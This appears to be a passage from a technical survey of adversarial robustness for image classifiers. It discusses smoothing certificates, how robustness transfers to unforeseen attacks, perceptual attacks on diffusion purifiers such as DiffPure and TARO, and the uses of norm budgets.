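For brightness, the usual smoothing theorem works with very little change. The system adds the same random number to every value in the image, instead of separate noise to each. If that number has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the lower bound on the winning label's share is 98.9%, the label stays the same for any uniform change in brightness of up to 0.1 × 2.29, or about 0.23. The largest such change has an L2 norm of 12.7 on CIFAR-10, 25 times the standard budget. This holds as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white, where the image file would clip the change. As in ordinary smoothing, a purifier can be applied after the random change.

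Whole-pixel shifts are simpler still, because there are only 49 ways to move an image by up to three pixels in each direction. The defender can test a deterministic classifier on all of them, provided they know how the software fills the empty edge. A randomised purifier would need a separate vote for each shift. Rotations are harder because the angle can take any value. Rotating an image also blends neighbouring pixels, so two rotations of 5° don't give exactly the same result as one of 10°, and a valid proof has to allow for that difference.

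Each of these certificates covers one family of changes, so neither covers an attack that brightens an image and also adds a patch.

### Does robustness carry over?

A defence might withstand attacks that its designers have neither proved it can resist nor tested it against. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) measured how well adversarially trained networks do this in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with one kind of attack, then tested it against that kind and a second. They counted an image as robust only if the network withstood both attacks on it.

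| Attacks allowed | Trained on L∞ 8/255 | Trained on L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack only | 47.47% | 66.65% |
| Also L∞ 12/255 | 28.09% | 6.44% |
| Also L2 1.0 | 24.94% | 34.72% |
| Also recolouring | 47.47% | 66.52% |
| Also small spatial distortions | 4.38% | 0.76% |

Recolouring made almost no difference, while spatial distortions, which move pixels slightly, caused the classifier to mislabel nearly every image. Both changes fall outside the norm ball, and a defender couldn't have predicted from the norm budget alone which one the classifier would withstand.

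Dai and colleagues trace the loss of robustness to how much a network's internal features can vary. If h(x) is the list of features for an image x, the variation over a set of allowed images N(x) is

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ],

where E is the average over images. They prove that moving from the training attack to a broader one raises the expected worst-case loss by at most a constant times the variation under the broader attack. A defender can't measure that variation for an unknown attack, but can train the network to have little variation under the known one and hope that the two are related.

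The relation can be weak for norm attacks. Across 315 networks trained against L2 attacks of size 0.5, adding L∞ attacks of size 8/255 increased the variation by a factor of up to 16. For networks trained against L∞ attacks, adding L2 attacks of size 0.5 hardly increased it. This fits the geometry, because the corners of the L∞ ball lie well outside the L2 ball.

Penalising variation during training raised accuracy under spatial distortions from 4.38% to 18.62% for the L∞ network and from 0.76% to 34.40% for the L2 network. Clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91% for the L∞ network and from 88.49% to 85.21% for the L2 network. Even with the penalty, only about 12% of images withstood all the attacks together.

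DiffPure's robustness varied less across norms than an adversarially trained network's did, but not every purifier is this consistent. One version of TARO had 88.27% robust accuracy at 8/255 in L∞ but only 69.21% at 0.5 in L2. The L2 figure rose after Wesego and Rooshenas added a term that stabilised TARO's updates.

### A perceptual attack on purifiers

Kassis and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers with an attack that limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, instead of a norm budget. Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, which a purifier's noise easily hides. Their attack makes smoother changes across neighbouring pixels, so more of the perturbation survives the noise and the denoising.

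The attack defeated the purifiers even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each CIFAR-10 image and eight of each ImageNet image. The ranges cover two classifiers for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.

| Purifier | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 2.73–3.13% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 72.5–77.3% | 0% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 92.2–93.4% | 0–0.39% |
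| GDMP | ImageNet | 71.9–75.0% | 0–0.39% |

DiffPure had kept 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the L∞ test with a vote. Adversarial training did no better than purification, as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.78%. Each test used 256 images, which is more than enough to establish differences this large.

It is less certain that people would overlook the changes. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS limit of 0.05 from earlier work that had found changes within that limit imperceptible, and didn't test it on human observers themselves. Räber, Aczel and colleagues say in *Keep It Real* (2025) that LPIPS correlates poorly with human perception. But an attacker trying to get past a content filter could make visible changes as long as the content remained clear.

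The result doesn't contradict any certificate. At DiffPure's noise level, 128 unanimous votes certify an L2 radius of less than 0.3, and changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by two grey levels exceeds that. A larger certified radius would rule out more of these perturbations, but Kassis and colleagues don't limit the perturbations' L2 norm, so the attacker could look for a larger one that still scored well on LPIPS.

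### How strong is TARO's result?

In 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas reported that TARO kept 90.10% accuracy under the same kind of attack, while a DiffPure-style purifier fell to zero. They used 64 images in each of three trials, so 173 of TARO's 192 labels were correct. The margin of error is between four and eight points, depending on whether the trials used different images, so chance can't explain the gap between the two.

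The main doubt is whether the attack could exploit TARO's weaknesses. TARO updates each image 20 times, and a proper attack has to calculate how a change to the submitted image affects every update. A test that leaves this out can greatly overstate robustness. CLIPure, another purifier that works by repeated updates, had a reported robust accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10, which fell to zero when Wesego and Rooshenas included the missing part of the gradient. They used approximate gradients for some of their tests of TARO and the full calculation for another, but don't say which they used for the perceptual attack.

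Other details suggest that the attack was weak. It averaged gradients over 20 noise samples, compared with 128 in the original CIFAR-10 test. This version of TARO classifies between 91% and 93% of unattacked images correctly, so the attack lowered accuracy by a few points at most. Wesego and Rooshenas also tested TARO on images they had made to fool DiffPure, a different purifier, and it labelled 94.7% of them correctly. Accuracy was less than five points lower when they attacked TARO directly.

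Wesego and Rooshenas also gave this version of TARO a model of typical perturbations, which they trained on attacks. They acknowledge that such a model makes a defence depend on the attacks in its training data, so the result gives little evidence of how TARO would handle a new kind of attack.

The 90.10% accuracy is best read as an upper estimate from the defence's own designers. An independent test with full gradients and more noise samples would be more informative. It should also loosen the perceptual limit step by step to check that the attack works. Accuracy has to approach zero once the attacker can replace the whole image, so if it stayed near 90%, the attack would be at fault.

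### Where a norm budget still helps

One argument for norm budgets is that they give researchers a problem on which to measure progress. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones.

This argument is strongest for certificates because a later attack can't overturn a correct proof. Certified results on the same dataset and budget therefore remain comparable for years. The argument is weaker for empirical results, which later attacks often lower. The hope that solutions would carry over has mostly failed so far, as the spatial distortions and the perceptual attack show.

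A classifier that must withstand every harmless change needs to be robust to small perturbations, but a particular product can sometimes be secure without that robustness. If attackers on a content filter only crop images and add borders, the filter can stop them without being robust to gradient attacks. Its designers might do better to train it on cropped images and limit repeated uploads.

A certificate can also rule out one kind of attack, which is most valuable when the attacker has to start from a particular image and has reason to avoid visible changes. Suppose a site wants to block copies of a known banned photograph. If the filter labels the photograph correctly with a certified L2 radius of 0.5, it will block every copy within that distance, however much computing power the uploader has. The uploader can still crop the photograph, but the site could use a separate check for cropped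 copies. The same certificate offers almost no protection against a troll who can submit any banned picture, because the troll can keep trying different ones.
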